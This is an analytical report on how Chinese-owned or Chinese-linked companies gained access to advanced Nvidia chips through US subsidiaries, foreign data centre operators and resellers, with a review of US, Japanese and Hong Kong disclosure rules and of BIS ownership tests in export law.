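Megaspeed's beneficial owner was hard to identify, but some of Nvidia's other customers have Chinese parents that anyone can look up. On 25 November 2026, two days after BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, CBS News published *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), an investigation of two such customers: Aivres, which builds servers, and RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose. Both are official Nvidia partners. CBS reported no US government accusation of wrongdoing against either company, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the investigation, *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

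CBS reviewed dozens of corporate filings, court records and Nvidia's business relationships since 2023. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that uses public data to trace smuggling and sanctions violations, examined the ownership records at CBS's request. ChinaTechNews' *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the findings. CBS found that Chinese companies own both Aivres and RiCloud AI, and that some of the chips were then leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. It could not establish how many chips had reached China because, it said, the trade involves many layers of ownership and supply.

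| California company | Chinese parent | Public evidence of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Aivres | Inspur Group, on the Entity List since March 2023 | Aivres used the Inspur name until 2023 |
| RiCloud AI | Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, with headquarters in Shenzhen | Yuxing's shares trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange |

### Aivres and the blacklisting of Inspur

BIS put Inspur Group, one of China's largest server makers, on the Entity List in March 2023 because of its work for the Chinese military. Soon afterwards, Inspur's California business changed its name to Aivres. It kept the same offices and staff, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarises a September 2026 New York Times investigation.

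Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist* reports that, after BIS listed Inspur Group by name, chip companies were trying to work out in 2023 whether they also had to stop supplying its subsidiaries. In March 2025 BIS listed several of those subsidiaries, including a branch in Taiwan. This closed a "critical loophole", according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. But the new listings did not include Aivres, which was still not on the list in September 2026, according to Asia Times.

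One possible reason is that the Entity List is for foreign parties, and a company incorporated in California is not foreign under the EAR. BIS can stop a US company from taking part in exports by issuing a denial order, but it normally needs evidence of a violation or an imminent one. It can list a foreign company based only on the risk it poses.

Accounts of Inspur's stake in Aivres differ. CBS and Asia Times call Aivres a subsidiary, while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* mentions claims that Inspur owns only part of it. The old name, the offices and the staff are good evidence of a connection, but they don't show what percentage Inspur owns. That percentage would matter under any rule with a 50 percent threshold, such as the suspended Affiliates Rule.

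### What Aivres exported

Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, according to the New York Times investigation. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. The newspaper took these figures from trade records it analysed with ImportGenius, a company that collects shipping data. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) gives only the $3 billion figure, which is why press accounts seem inconsistent.

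The buyers included Megaspeed and Aolani, a Malaysian company. Both provide cloud computing to Chinese technology groups, among them Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The trade data fit Megaspeed's internal records, which also list deals with a supplier linked to Inspur, according to The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* (2026).

IANS states that the exports reached China through Southeast Asia. Other, more careful summaries of the same investigation describe servers that stayed in Southeast Asian data centres and did work for Chinese customers, an arrangement that was often lawful at the time.

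The New York Times found a separate flow of servers into China through a Chinese company called Maginfra, which imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. Over 1,500 of them had prices typical of high-end AI machines. Maginfra has no recorded direct ownership link to Inspur, but it has a state-owned background and an address near Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors on its patents used to work for Inspur. These details come from the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026). They suggest a relationship between Maginfra and Inspur, but they do not show that Aivres supplied the machines. Prices are also weaker evidence than serial numbers, because they only indicate what kind of server was probably shipped.

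Aivres's declared exports are far larger than the smuggling researchers have documented shipment by shipment. In a September report, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. On average, Aivres exported more than that every two days. C4ADS warns that its figures almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents.

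Inspur, Aivres, Maginfra, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to The New York Times. Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business, but four officials who spoke anonymously to the newspaper did not make clear how far the inquiry had got.

### RiCloud AI and the whisky company

RiCloud AI's owner, Yuxing InfoTech, is easier to identify because it is listed in Hong Kong, where it must publish accounts and its large shareholders must declare their stakes. Its chief executive, Cong Yu, is also a co-owner and runs a related RiCloud company in California. But Nvidia treats the transactions as sales to a US company in its public filings, because the customer is RiCloud AI Inc.

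CBS also looked into the backgrounds of Yuxing's managers. Yu has a degree from a Chinese military college. The chairman, Li Qiang, used to chair Global Switch, a data centre company that Australia's defence department stopped using in June 2024 over national security concerns. These facts might reasonably lead a supplier to ask more questions, but neither affects whether a sale needs a licence.

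RiCloud's best-known customer is Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Nasdaq-listed Taiwanese whisky importer. CBS reported that RiCloud had signed a $120 million agreement to lease the importer 300 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips, but Agencia Comercial Spirits' *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, describes a non-binding letter of intent dated 15 January 2026. The number of servers and the price are estimates, subject to final configuration, availability and commercial confirmation.

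The proposed deal was very large for Agencia, a whisky importer that made a profit of $609,000 in 2025. That profit would buy one and a half servers at $400,000 each. The $3.5 million deposit alone was almost six times the year's profit. A server of this type usually holds eight chips, so the lease would have given Agencia control of about 2,400 chips.

Agencia said in February that it was reviewing opportunities outside the whisky business, and it had signed a second non-binding letter alongside RiCloud's, according to w.media's *Taiwanese whisky company contemplates foray into data centers!* (2026). By July it had signed firm contracts. It announced a data centre in West Java, Indonesia, with a construction contract worth $40 million to $50 million and $10.1 million of network equipment, according to Benzinga's *Agencia Commercial Spirits Expands Into AI Computing Infrastructure In Indonesia*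 (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that it has committed between $488 million and $598 million to AI data centre deals this year. Agencia did not respond to CBS.

Agencia made these commitments after Li became its chairman, according to ChinaTechNews. If that is correct, the same person chairs both Agencia and the parent of the company that offered to lease it the servers. This is legal, but a supplier assessing whether Agencia was an independent customer would want to know. The supplier would not learn it from a list of shareholders, because a chairman need not own shares.

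### Why a sale within the United States is not an export

When Nvidia delivers chips to Aivres in California, no goods leave the country, so the delivery is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Both BIS's licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent and the Entity List restrictions cover only these three kinds of transaction. A Chinese-owned company can therefore take delivery in San Jose without a licence.

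The EAR apply based on where the goods are, regardless of the address on the invoice. If a California company orders chips and has them sent straight from a factory in Taiwan to an assembly plant in Malaysia, the EAR apply to that shipment even though the buyer and seller are both American.

The EAR treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export", which may need a licence. This rule covers know-how, such as the design of a chip, but not the sale of a finished server. In any case, the EAR do not count a company incorporated in California as a foreign person, whoever its shareholders are.

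TweakTown's *Loophole* describes how Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's H100 chips bought or rented them in the United States and ran them there.

One reason to require licences for exports but not for domestic sales is that US officials can inspect a server in San Jose and a US court can order its owner to produce records, neither of which is easy in Shenzhen. Requiring a licence for domestic sales would also burden the many foreign-owned companies that buy chips in the United States for ordinary purposes. The counterargument is that chips are easy to move and even easier to use remotely. Once the buyer has the servers, the authorities depend largely on the buyer to apply for a licence before shipping them abroad.

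### When the servers leave the country

The servers may need a licence once someone ships them abroad. In 2025, sending them to Malaysia did not yet require a licence on the basis of destination alone. If Aivres had shipped a rack there from California that year, it would have had to check only whether the recipient had a Chinese headquarters or parent, and whether Inspur Group or another listed party was buying, receiving or using the servers.

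Aivres would not have had to consider its own parent, because both checks apply to the parties that receive the goods, not to the exporter's owners. A company with a blacklisted parent could therefore lawfully export billions of dollars of AI servers, as long as its customers passed both checks.

Inspur's involvement could still have made a sale illegal. IANS points out that US law bars any company in the world from buying restricted products on behalf of a blacklisted one. If Inspur Group ordered or paid for servers through Aivres, investigators could argue that Inspur was the real purchaser. Aivres's ownership is a reason to investigate, but the evidence would have to come from orders, payments and correspondence.

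Whether the shipment needed a licence would have depended on who was going to run the leased servers. If Agencia was going to run them at its site in West Java, an exporter would have had to check Agencia, whose head office is in Taichung, Taiwan. If RiCloud was going to run them there, the shipment would have needed a licence because RiCloud's parent is in Shenzhen. A lease can make it unclear which company is running the servers, because RiCloud would still own them and might continue to maintain them. Since November 2026, the shipment would need a licence in either case.

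### The servers in Jakarta

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal traced one group of Aivres servers from California to their final user. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, which built them into servers for Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and healthcare, then used the servers remotely. Tom's Hardware gives the total as 2,300 Blackwell chips in 32 GB200 racks (at 72 chips per rack, 32 racks would hold 2,304).

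Lawyers who specialise in export controls told the newspaper that the arrangement complied with US rules at the time. Nvidia's sale to Aivres was domestic. Aivres's sale to Indosat was an export, but Indosat is an Indonesian company and such exports to Indonesia did not yet require a licence. No hardware moved when INF Tech logged in from Shanghai. The end-use controls then in force could still have applied to work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the summaries of the investigation mention no such purpose.

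Aivres did not respond to The Wall Street Journal, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. A former assistant secretary of commerce told the newspaper that a rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have let the government scrutinise the chips' buyers as well as the exporter. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, which in her view left companies to do the checking themselves.

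Better ownership records would have changed little here. Indosat was a well-known company, and a seller could have confirmed its nationality in minutes. To learn about INF Tech, the seller would have had to ask Indosat who would rent the servers, and under the rules at the time the answer would probably not have stopped the sale.

### What Nvidia could have checked

RiCloud AI became an Nvidia partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later became a preferred partner. This status brings priority access to advanced chips, as well as software and technical support. Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about the background checks it had done beforehand.

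BIS's May 2025 red flags also apply to domestic customers. Any company founded in 2025 raises one, because it cannot have received advanced chips before October 2022. Many legitimate AI cloud companies are just as young, so this flag is weak evidence of a problem. It still obliges the seller to inquire, and an inquiry into RiCloud would soon have led to Yuxing and Shenzhen.

It is less clear what the seller should have done next. BIS's red flag on ownership applies when the seller cannot trace a customer's parent company. An American-owned company that kept its shareholders secret would therefore raise the flag, but a customer that openly names a parent in Shenzhen does not, and the domestic sale needs no licence. The seller can most usefully ask an openly Chinese-owned buyer where the servers will go and who will run them. The contract can also ban unapproved resale or removal of the servers.

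Reuters reported that Nvidia executives faced questions about their dealings with Inspur as early as 2023. In May 2026 Nvidia nonetheless named Aivres as one of more than 20 companies starting full production of servers with its next generation of technology, and in November its website still listed Aivres as an "elite" partner, the highest rank. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that the company does not support diversion, sells to well-known partners and works with them to ensure that all sales comply with US export controls. Nvidia's sales to Aivres may well have complied, given how the EAR treat domestic sales.

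C4ADS wants chip makers to do more than the law requires. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that they verify that their products reach only authorised buyers, and its September report calls for checks on end users after the sale. Mishel Kondi, the C4ADS analyst who commented on the CBS findings, said every leading technology company should "map where it is exposed". For Nvidia, that would mean tracking the servers that Aivres and RiCloud sell or lease.

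Some suppliers already report customers they distrust. 2CRSi, a server maker and Nvidia partner, disclosed in October 2026 that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client that "we ourselves had reported to the authorities", according to Deutscher.

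## Datasection and Tencent: what listed companies must say about their customers

Anyone can trace RiCloud AI's owner because its parent is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Listed companies have to publish details about their large shareholders, but the rules on disclosing customers are much looser. Datasection, a listed data centre operator in Tokyo, published the price, length and location of its biggest contracts, the chip model, and the name of the reseller it worked through, but withheld the name of the company that would use the chips. In December 2025 the Financial Times identified that company as Tencent, the Shenzhen technology group that runs the messaging service WeChat.

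### The evidence that the customer was Tencent

The Financial Times reported, in a passage quoted by Wccftech, that one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for a significant portion of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell processors. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party. Barron's also linked Tencent to Datasection that month, citing one person. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable.

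The claim that Tencent is the customer therefore rests on anonymous sources, but Datasection's own announcements support the rest of the story. It disclosed a $406 million contract in July 2025 and an $800 million one in October, just over $1.2 billion in total, both through the same intermediary. It also agreed to buy 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (5,000 B200s and 10,000 B300s). These facts would fit any cloud company of similar size to Tencent.

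### What Datasection published

Datasection began in 2000 as a data analytics company and entered the AI infrastructure business only in March 2024. In the year to March 2025 it had sales of 2.9 billion yen, about $20 million. On 4 July 2025 it announced that it would buy 625 servers for a site in Osaka. Datasection (2025) said in the press release that a "potential client", one of the world's largest cloud service providers, had asked for the cluster. So Datasection knew who wanted the computing power before it had a contract, and probably before it ordered the hardware.

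Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) announced the contract six days later. A second contract, for a data centre in Sydney, came in October. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), published on 19 December, reported that the price of the Sydney contract had risen because the customer had agreed to pay for setting up a cluster for its exclusive use, and because the chips had changed.

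| | Osaka, July 2025 | Sydney, October 2025 | Sydney, revised December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip model | B200 | B200 | B300 |
| Yearly fee | $135 million | $266 million | $297 million |
| Total over three years | $406 million | $800 million | $891 million, plus a $74 million setup fee |
| Total with a two-year extension | $677 million | $1,334 million | $1,485 million, plus the setup fee |

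These figures are detailed enough to work out what the customer was paying. The Osaka contract covers 5,000 chips, so $135 million a year is about $27,000 per chip, or $3.09 an hour.

In its notices, Datasection also described the intermediary, NowNaw Japan, a private Tokyo company founded in October 2022 with capital of 10 million yen (about $69,000). Its representative director, Reika Omi, owns 90 percent of it. Datasection did not name the owner of the other 10 percent. Datasection had also hired NowNaw to develop TAIZA, the software that runs its clusters, and to help operate the first data centre.

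Datasection withheld NowNaw's finances because of confidentiality obligations, so investors could not judge whether a company with $69,000 of capital could pay $135 million a year if the customer behind it stopped paying. It also withheld all information about the customer, citing confidentiality and the customer's request. The Japanese version of the July notice, Datasection's *大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025), adds that Datasection had no capital, personnel, business or related-party ties with the customer, but the English version leaves this out.

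### What the annual report added

Datasection's *Annual Securities Report* (2026), filed on 29 June 2026, shows how dependent the company had become on this business. Sales in the year to March 2026 rose more than elevenfold to 33.6 billion yen, and NowNaw accounted for 90.7 percent of them. By then the unnamed cloud provider had three contracts with Datasection, all through NowNaw, and one had been in service since September 2025.

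The July contract does not account for all this money. Seven months at the agreed price would come to about 12 billion yen, but NowNaw paid 30.5 billion. Datasection forecast 79.9 billion yen for the following year from the project already in service, about four times the yearly fee in the July notice. The customer may have taken more capacity, or NowNaw may have bought something else as well.

It is also unclear who owned the chips. Benzinga (2025), summarising the Financial Times, reported that Datasection owned the B200 processors in the Osaka area. But Datasection's total assets in March 2026 were 28.6 billion yen, less than half the 65 billion it was planning to spend on a data centre in Chiba with a similar number of chips. Its largest cost was 25.2 billion yen in "server usage fees", which suggests that it was renting much of the hardware and reselling its use. The owner could be an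 outside lessor or one of the ten subsidiaries that Datasection leaves out of its consolidated accounts.

The report's section on business risks covers earthquakes, exchange rates, patents and the difficulty of recruiting engineers. It has general warnings about geopolitics and changes in the law, but nothing specific on export controls or on losing the customer that accounts for nine-tenths of sales. Datasection filed the report six months after the press had named Tencent, when both risks were obvious.

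### Whether the arrangement was lawful

The Financial Times called the strategy legal but "geopolitically fraught". Its description of the strategy as legal is consistent with the US rules in force in 2025. Japan and Australia were not destinations that required a licence for these chips, and Datasection is headquartered in Tokyo. Renting out computing power was not an export, and the press reports mention no military purpose that could have triggered BIS's end-use controls.

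A careful supplier would still have had good reason to ask what Tencent meant to compute, because the US Defense Department had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Tencent rejects that description, and the list doesn't determine whether an export needs a licence. Following BIS's May 2025 guidance, the Taiwanese server makers Giga Computing and Inventec could also have asked Datasection whether any of its users had their headquarters in China. If Datasection had truthfully named Tencent, the suppliers would have had to inquire further, but the answer would not by itself have blocked the sale.

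Datasection's own ownership also raised a question. In October 2025 it gave First Plus Financial Holdings, a Singapore company that was already a shareholder, the right to buy 44 million new shares. Using all of these rights would have given First Plus 44 million of about 68 million shares and made it the majority owner. First Plus needed Datasection's approval to go above 33 percent, and by March 2026 it had not used its right to nominate two directors. A server maker applying BIS's headquarters test would still have wanted to know who owned First Plus, and could not have learned this from Datasection's Tokyo listing alone.

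### What has happened since

Datasection had expected to start operations at the Sydney project in March 2026, but materials and equipment arrived late. According to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*, the delay contributed to annual sales about 10 percent below the company's own revised forecast. On 17 July Datasection (2026) announced that B300 servers were arriving at what it called its first AI data centre in Japan. The company was still preparing the site for use, which is further evidence that the service running since September 2025 used someone else's facilities.

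Datasection forecast sales of 162 billion yen for the year to March 2027, 98 percent from data centre projects. If the main customer was Tencent, the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 meant that further chips for these projects would generally need a licence. In early December, four people familiar with the matter told reporters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Datasection's investors therefore had a strong financial interest in knowing whether Tencent was the customer, whether or not they cared about national security.

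### Who counts as a customer in the accounts

The US accounting standard on business segments, ASC 280, and its international counterpart, IFRS 8, have almost the same wording on major customers. If a single external customer accounts for 10 percent or more of a company's revenue, the company must disclose that fact, the amount, and the part of the business that earns it. But it "need not disclose the identity of a major customer", so a typical note in an annual report reads "Customer A, 23 percent".

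The threshold applies only to the direct buyer. The accounting standards on revenue define a customer as a party that has contracted with the company to obtain its goods or services. A reseller's client has contracted with the reseller, so it is not the operator's customer, however much of the computing power it uses. The standards do require a company to count buyers it knows to be under common control as one customer. This would cover two subsidiaries of the same group, but not two independent resellers serving the same end user.

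Japan's segment standard, which Datasection follows, is stricter because it requires companies to name any customer above the 10 percent threshold. Datasection therefore publicly disclosed that NowNaw accounted for 90.7 percent of its sales. But NowNaw is a private reseller, and investors could not learn from this disclosure who its customers were.

### What US securities law requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sets its own disclosure rules in Regulation S-K. Companies describing their business must disclose "any dependence on" particular products or customers if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. An operator that earned 60 percent of its revenue from one customer would have to explain that reliance, but the rule no longer requires it to name the customer, even though many investors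 would find the explanation incomplete without the name.

Until November 2020, Regulation S-K required a company to name any customer that accounted for 10 percent or more of its revenue, if losing that customer would do it serious harm. The SEC then replaced this rule with broader wording, as part of a move from fixed requirements towards letting companies judge what is material.

A company must also file its material contracts, including ordinary sales contracts on which its business is "substantially dependent". The public can read everything in them except the terms the company redacts. Since 2019 companies have been able to redact terms without asking the SEC first, provided that the information is not material and is of a kind the company treats as private or confidential. The SEC can ask to see the full text later. A company would struggle to argue that the name of a customer with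 60 percent of its revenue is immaterial. But if that customer is a reseller, the company can publish the full contract without naming the end user, which never signed it.

### Tokyo's rules on timely disclosure

The Tokyo Stock Exchange requires listed companies to announce important events promptly. Its rules list many specific events, such as buying major assets or entering a business alliance, and also require companies to disclose anything else that would significantly affect investors' decisions. A company must also revise its published forecast if it expects sales to differ by 10 percent or more, or profit by 30 percent or more. A contract worth several times Datasection's yearly sales was well above any such threshold.

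Datasection's notices follow the exchange's usual format for describing a counterparty, which covers its address, representative, capital, main shareholders and ties to the listed company. A company can leave an item blank if it gives confidentiality as the reason. The July notice on the exchange's website omits NowNaw's finances and the customer's name. Investors still learned that there was an undisclosed customer and roughly how much the deal was worth, which is more than many private operators publish.

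### Hong Kong's rules on large transactions

Hong Kong's listing rules require more information about the other party, but only for some kinds of deal. RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, trades on GEM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, where the rules on large transactions closely match those of the main market. These rules cover purchases and sales of assets and certain leases. A company must announce a deal that comes to 5 percent or more when measured against its assets, revenue, profits or market value, and at 25 percent it generally needs its shareholders' approval as well.

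The company must identify the other party and describe its business in the announcement. Its directors must also confirm, after making reasonable enquiries, that both the other party and "the ultimate beneficial owner of the counterparty" are independent of the company and its insiders. They cannot honestly confirm this without finding out who the owner is, and Hong Kong companies often name the owner in the announcement. The purpose is to stop directors from enriching themselves through deals with friends or relatives, but a chip supplier could also use this information to trace a buyer's ownership.

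If RiCloud bought $120 million of servers, Yuxing would probably have to announce the purchase, because it would exceed the 5 percent threshold for any parent worth less than $2.4 billion. But the announcement would describe the seller of the servers. Investors would learn about the customer only if the lease also counted as a large transaction, and the rules exempt ordinary revenue-earning business. Renting out servers by the month would normally be exempt. A long lease that passes most of the benefits and risks of ownership to the customer might not be, because accountants treat it much like a sale.

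RiCloud's letter of intent with the whisky importer Agencia was not binding, so it would not have counted as a completed deal. If it had become a long lease of the second kind, Yuxing would have had to describe Agencia and check its ownership. According to ChinaTechNews, Li Qiang chairs both companies, which that check should have revealed. Whether the exchange would then have treated Agencia as connected to Yuxing depends mainly on how much of Agencia Li owned, since chairing a company does not by itself make it his associate under the rules. Agencia's own clients would not have appeared in the announcement.

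Yuxing's annual report discloses even less about its customers. Hong Kong companies must publish the share of sales that goes to their largest customer and to their five largest combined, but need not name them.

### An operator with a single large reseller

An invented operator, Hazel Compute, has yearly revenue of $500 million, of which $300 million, or 60 percent, comes from a private reseller, Linden Cloud. Linden resells five-sixths of the capacity it buys from Hazel to a games company in Shenzhen, which therefore accounts for $250 million, or half, of Hazel's revenue.

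| Rules | What Hazel would publish about the $300 million |
|---|---|
| International standard | One customer accounts for 60 percent of revenue; no name needed |
| US standard and Regulation S-K | The same, with an explanation of Hazel's dependence on it and a copy of the contract, possibly with redactions |
| Japanese standard | Linden Cloud accounts for 60 percent of revenue |
| Hong Kong annual report | The largest customer accounts for 60 percent of sales; no name needed |

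Hazel can comply with any of these without mentioning the games company. Its auditors would check that Linden exists, that it received the service and that it paid. They would have little reason to check who logged in to the servers, because Hazel would have earned the same $300 million whoever it was.

The games company could be even harder to identify if it spread its orders. If it rented the same capacity through six unrelated resellers, each would bring Hazel about $42 million, or 8.3 percent of revenue. None would reach the 10 percent threshold, so Hazel might report no major customer, although half its revenue still depended on one company in Shenzhen.

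### How Nvidia divides its revenue by country

Further up the supply chain, Nvidia publishes its revenue by country, and press reports often use these figures to estimate its sales to China. US accounting rules require such a breakdown where the amounts are material, but each company can choose how to assign sales to countries as long as it explains its method. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia assigned sales by the customer's billing location, which is where it sends the invoice.

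Revenue figures by country can be misleading. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year, but less than 2 percent of revenue came from goods shipped there. Nvidia said that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and almost always have the products delivered elsewhere. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13 percent. That figure does not include computing power that Chinese companies rented from operators abroad.

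Datasection's chips show how the country can change at each step from sale to use. Nvidia would normally have sold them to the server makers, Giga Computing and Inventec. If it invoiced these companies at their head offices, it would have recorded the revenue under Taiwan. The servers were meant for Japan and Australia. If the Financial Times was right about Tencent, the computing power went to a company in China, and Nvidia's revenue breakdown would not show this.

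Dividing revenue by the customer's headquarters would correct for invoices sent to Singapore, but sales to Taiwanese server makers would still count as Taiwanese. The sale to RiCloud AI would still appear under the United States if Nvidia counted the California company that signed the order, but under China if it counted the parent's headquarters. Nvidia could fairly easily use the parent's headquarters for direct buyers with a known parent, but it can often only estimate for operators who buy from server makers. In the same annual report, Nvidia named none of the three direct customers that each accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue. Those names might not have identified any data centre operator, because Nvidia's direct customers include server makers and distributors.

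### Naming the largest users of computing power

The simplest reform would be to restore the SEC's old requirement to name major customers and apply it to sales of computing power. The rule would also have to cover end users, because an operator in Datasection's position could otherwise comply by naming only its reseller, NowNaw. It should apply to any end user that accounts for at least 10 percent of revenue and that the operator knows or could identify by asking its reseller. Datasection could have complied without much research, since it had built a cluster to its end user's request.

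The commercial harm from naming very large customers is easy to exaggerate. Operators would object that a rival that learns who rents a cluster, for how long and at what price knows whom to approach and when. But CoreWeave, an American operator that rents out Nvidia chips, disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that Microsoft had provided 62 percent of its revenue the year before, and it still sold its shares to the public. Datasection had already published its prices and contract lengths, which are arguably as useful to a competitor as customer names. Operators have a better case for keeping small customers' names secret, and a 10 percent threshold would not require them to disclose those names.

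### Publishing only the end users' countries

A milder option is for companies to publish the share of their computing revenue that comes from end users headquartered in each country. Hazel would report that half of its revenue depended on users headquartered in China, without naming the games company. This information is close to what a chip supplier needs to know under the US export rules.

It would protect customers' identities less well than it seems to. Datasection had already described its customer as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. If it had added "headquartered in China", readers could have narrowed the customer down to a handful of companies. The figures would also depend on resellers' answers, and auditors would find it hard to detect a false one. A company that did not know who its end users were could report them in an "unknown" category, and a large number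 there would be useful to a supplier or an investor.

Another objection is that securities law exists to protect investors, and what matters to them is not the same as what matters for national security. This is a real difficulty with a very large cloud company, where a Chinese military contractor that provided 0.5 percent of revenue would be trivial to investors but potentially serious to BIS. The two interests largely coincide for small operators with few customers. Datasection earned most of its revenue from one customer, and a change in US export rules could cut off the chips needed to serve that customer.

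Congress has also used securities law for foreign policy before. Since 2012, companies that report to the SEC have had to disclose certain dealings with Iran and with people under US sanctions, even when the amounts are too small to matter to investors. Another law requires companies to report whether their products contain minerals that may have financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A US appeals court struck down part of the minerals rule in 2014, and again on rehearing in 2015, finding that it violated companies' freedom of speech by forcing them to describe their own products in prescribed terms. A requirement to publish facts about customers' headquarters would be easier to defend than one that made companies label themselves a security risk.

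### Filing the names confidentially

Operators could instead give the names of their large end users to a regulator in confidence. This would meet most of the commercial objection and let the regulator look for patterns that no single supplier could see, such as one company renting through six resellers. The Iran rules are a partial model. A company that discloses dealings covered by those rules must also send the SEC a separate notice. The SEC passes the notice to the president and Congress, and the president must open an investigation.

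The drawback is that chip suppliers, such as a server maker with an order from Datasection, would learn nothing unless BIS acted on the names and warned them. The SEC also has little experience in judging whether a cluster in Osaka raises an export control problem, so it would have to forward the filings to BIS. It might be simpler for operators to send them to BIS directly. This would no longer be securities disclosure, and it could cover private companies as well.

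It matters that disclosure rules cover private companies, because stricter rules for listed ones may lead operators to stay private. Companies go public mainly to raise money, and AI operators can raise it in other ways. Megaspeed grew to billions of dollars in business without a listing, partly by using large deposits from a customer. Datasection also plans to use customers' advance payments to help pay for its data centres. An operator whose main client insists on secrecy might well stay private and rely on such payments. A listed company could also move the client's contract to a private affiliate and report only the fees the affiliate pays it.

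Securities rules also have limited reach across borders. A new SEC disclosure rule would probably not have applied to Datasection. Its shares trade over the counter in the United States, but it is listed in Tokyo, and foreign companies in that position can usually avoid the SEC's reporting requirements by publishing their home-country documents in English. Japan's regulators or the Tokyo exchange would have had to require the customer's name, to support an American export control that Japan does not itself enforce.

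## The Affiliates Rule and the headquarters test: ownership in US export law

Even when stock exchange rules leave a chip supplier unsure who owns a buyer, US export law requires the supplier to find out, because ownership can decide whether a sale needs a licence. BIS has written two ownership tests. The headquarters test covers any company that is based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025 and suspended six weeks later, covers companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or certain other US lists.

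A company can pass one test and fail the other. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen software firm fails the headquarters test, but the Affiliates Rule would not cover it if none of its owners is on a list. A Dutch company owned by a listed trading firm in Turkey passes the headquarters test because Turkey is not under a US arms embargo, but the Affiliates Rule would cover it.

| | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule |
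|---|---|---|
| What the exporter must establish | Where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | Whether listed parties own 50 percent or more of the buyer |
| Goods covered | Advanced AI chips and products that contain them | Whatever the listed owner's entry covers, often everything subject to the EAR |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since November 2023 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

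### The headquarters test from 2023 to 2025

The headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023. It originally applied only if the exporter had "knowledge", at the time of the sale, that the chips were going to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. An exporter deceived by a convincing front company had therefore not broken the rule.

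In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips. BIS made the headquarters test for those chips part of the new requirement. Four months later, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The headquarters test was now in a part of the regulations that BIS had promised not to enforce. A seller could take the announcement to mean that BIS had dropped only what the Diffusion Rule had added, or the whole requirement, including the older test. On the second reading, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company could buy Blackwell chips without a licence, because sales to Malaysia did not yet need one.

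The move also put the test in a section that imposes strict liability, as Hogan Lovells points out. If Megaspeed had a Chinese headquarters or parent, a server maker that sold to it in 2024 would have broken the original version only if it had knowledge of that fact, but a sale today would be a violation even without that knowledge.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the headquarters test, which applies to "all destinations outside the United States". BIS reasoned that the test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise of non-enforcement covered only sales to companies without a headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

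BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on 17 June, adds that the guidance also covers products containing the chips. This matters because data centre operators mostly buy complete servers.

Some operators might already have received chips without the required licence. BIS said that "bona fide operators" whose activities otherwise comply with the EAR could keep using, storing and servicing these chips until further notice. Without this assurance, an operator that learned its chips had arrived illegally could have broken the law by continuing to use them. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operators", and advises operators to reassess their obligations before they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services.

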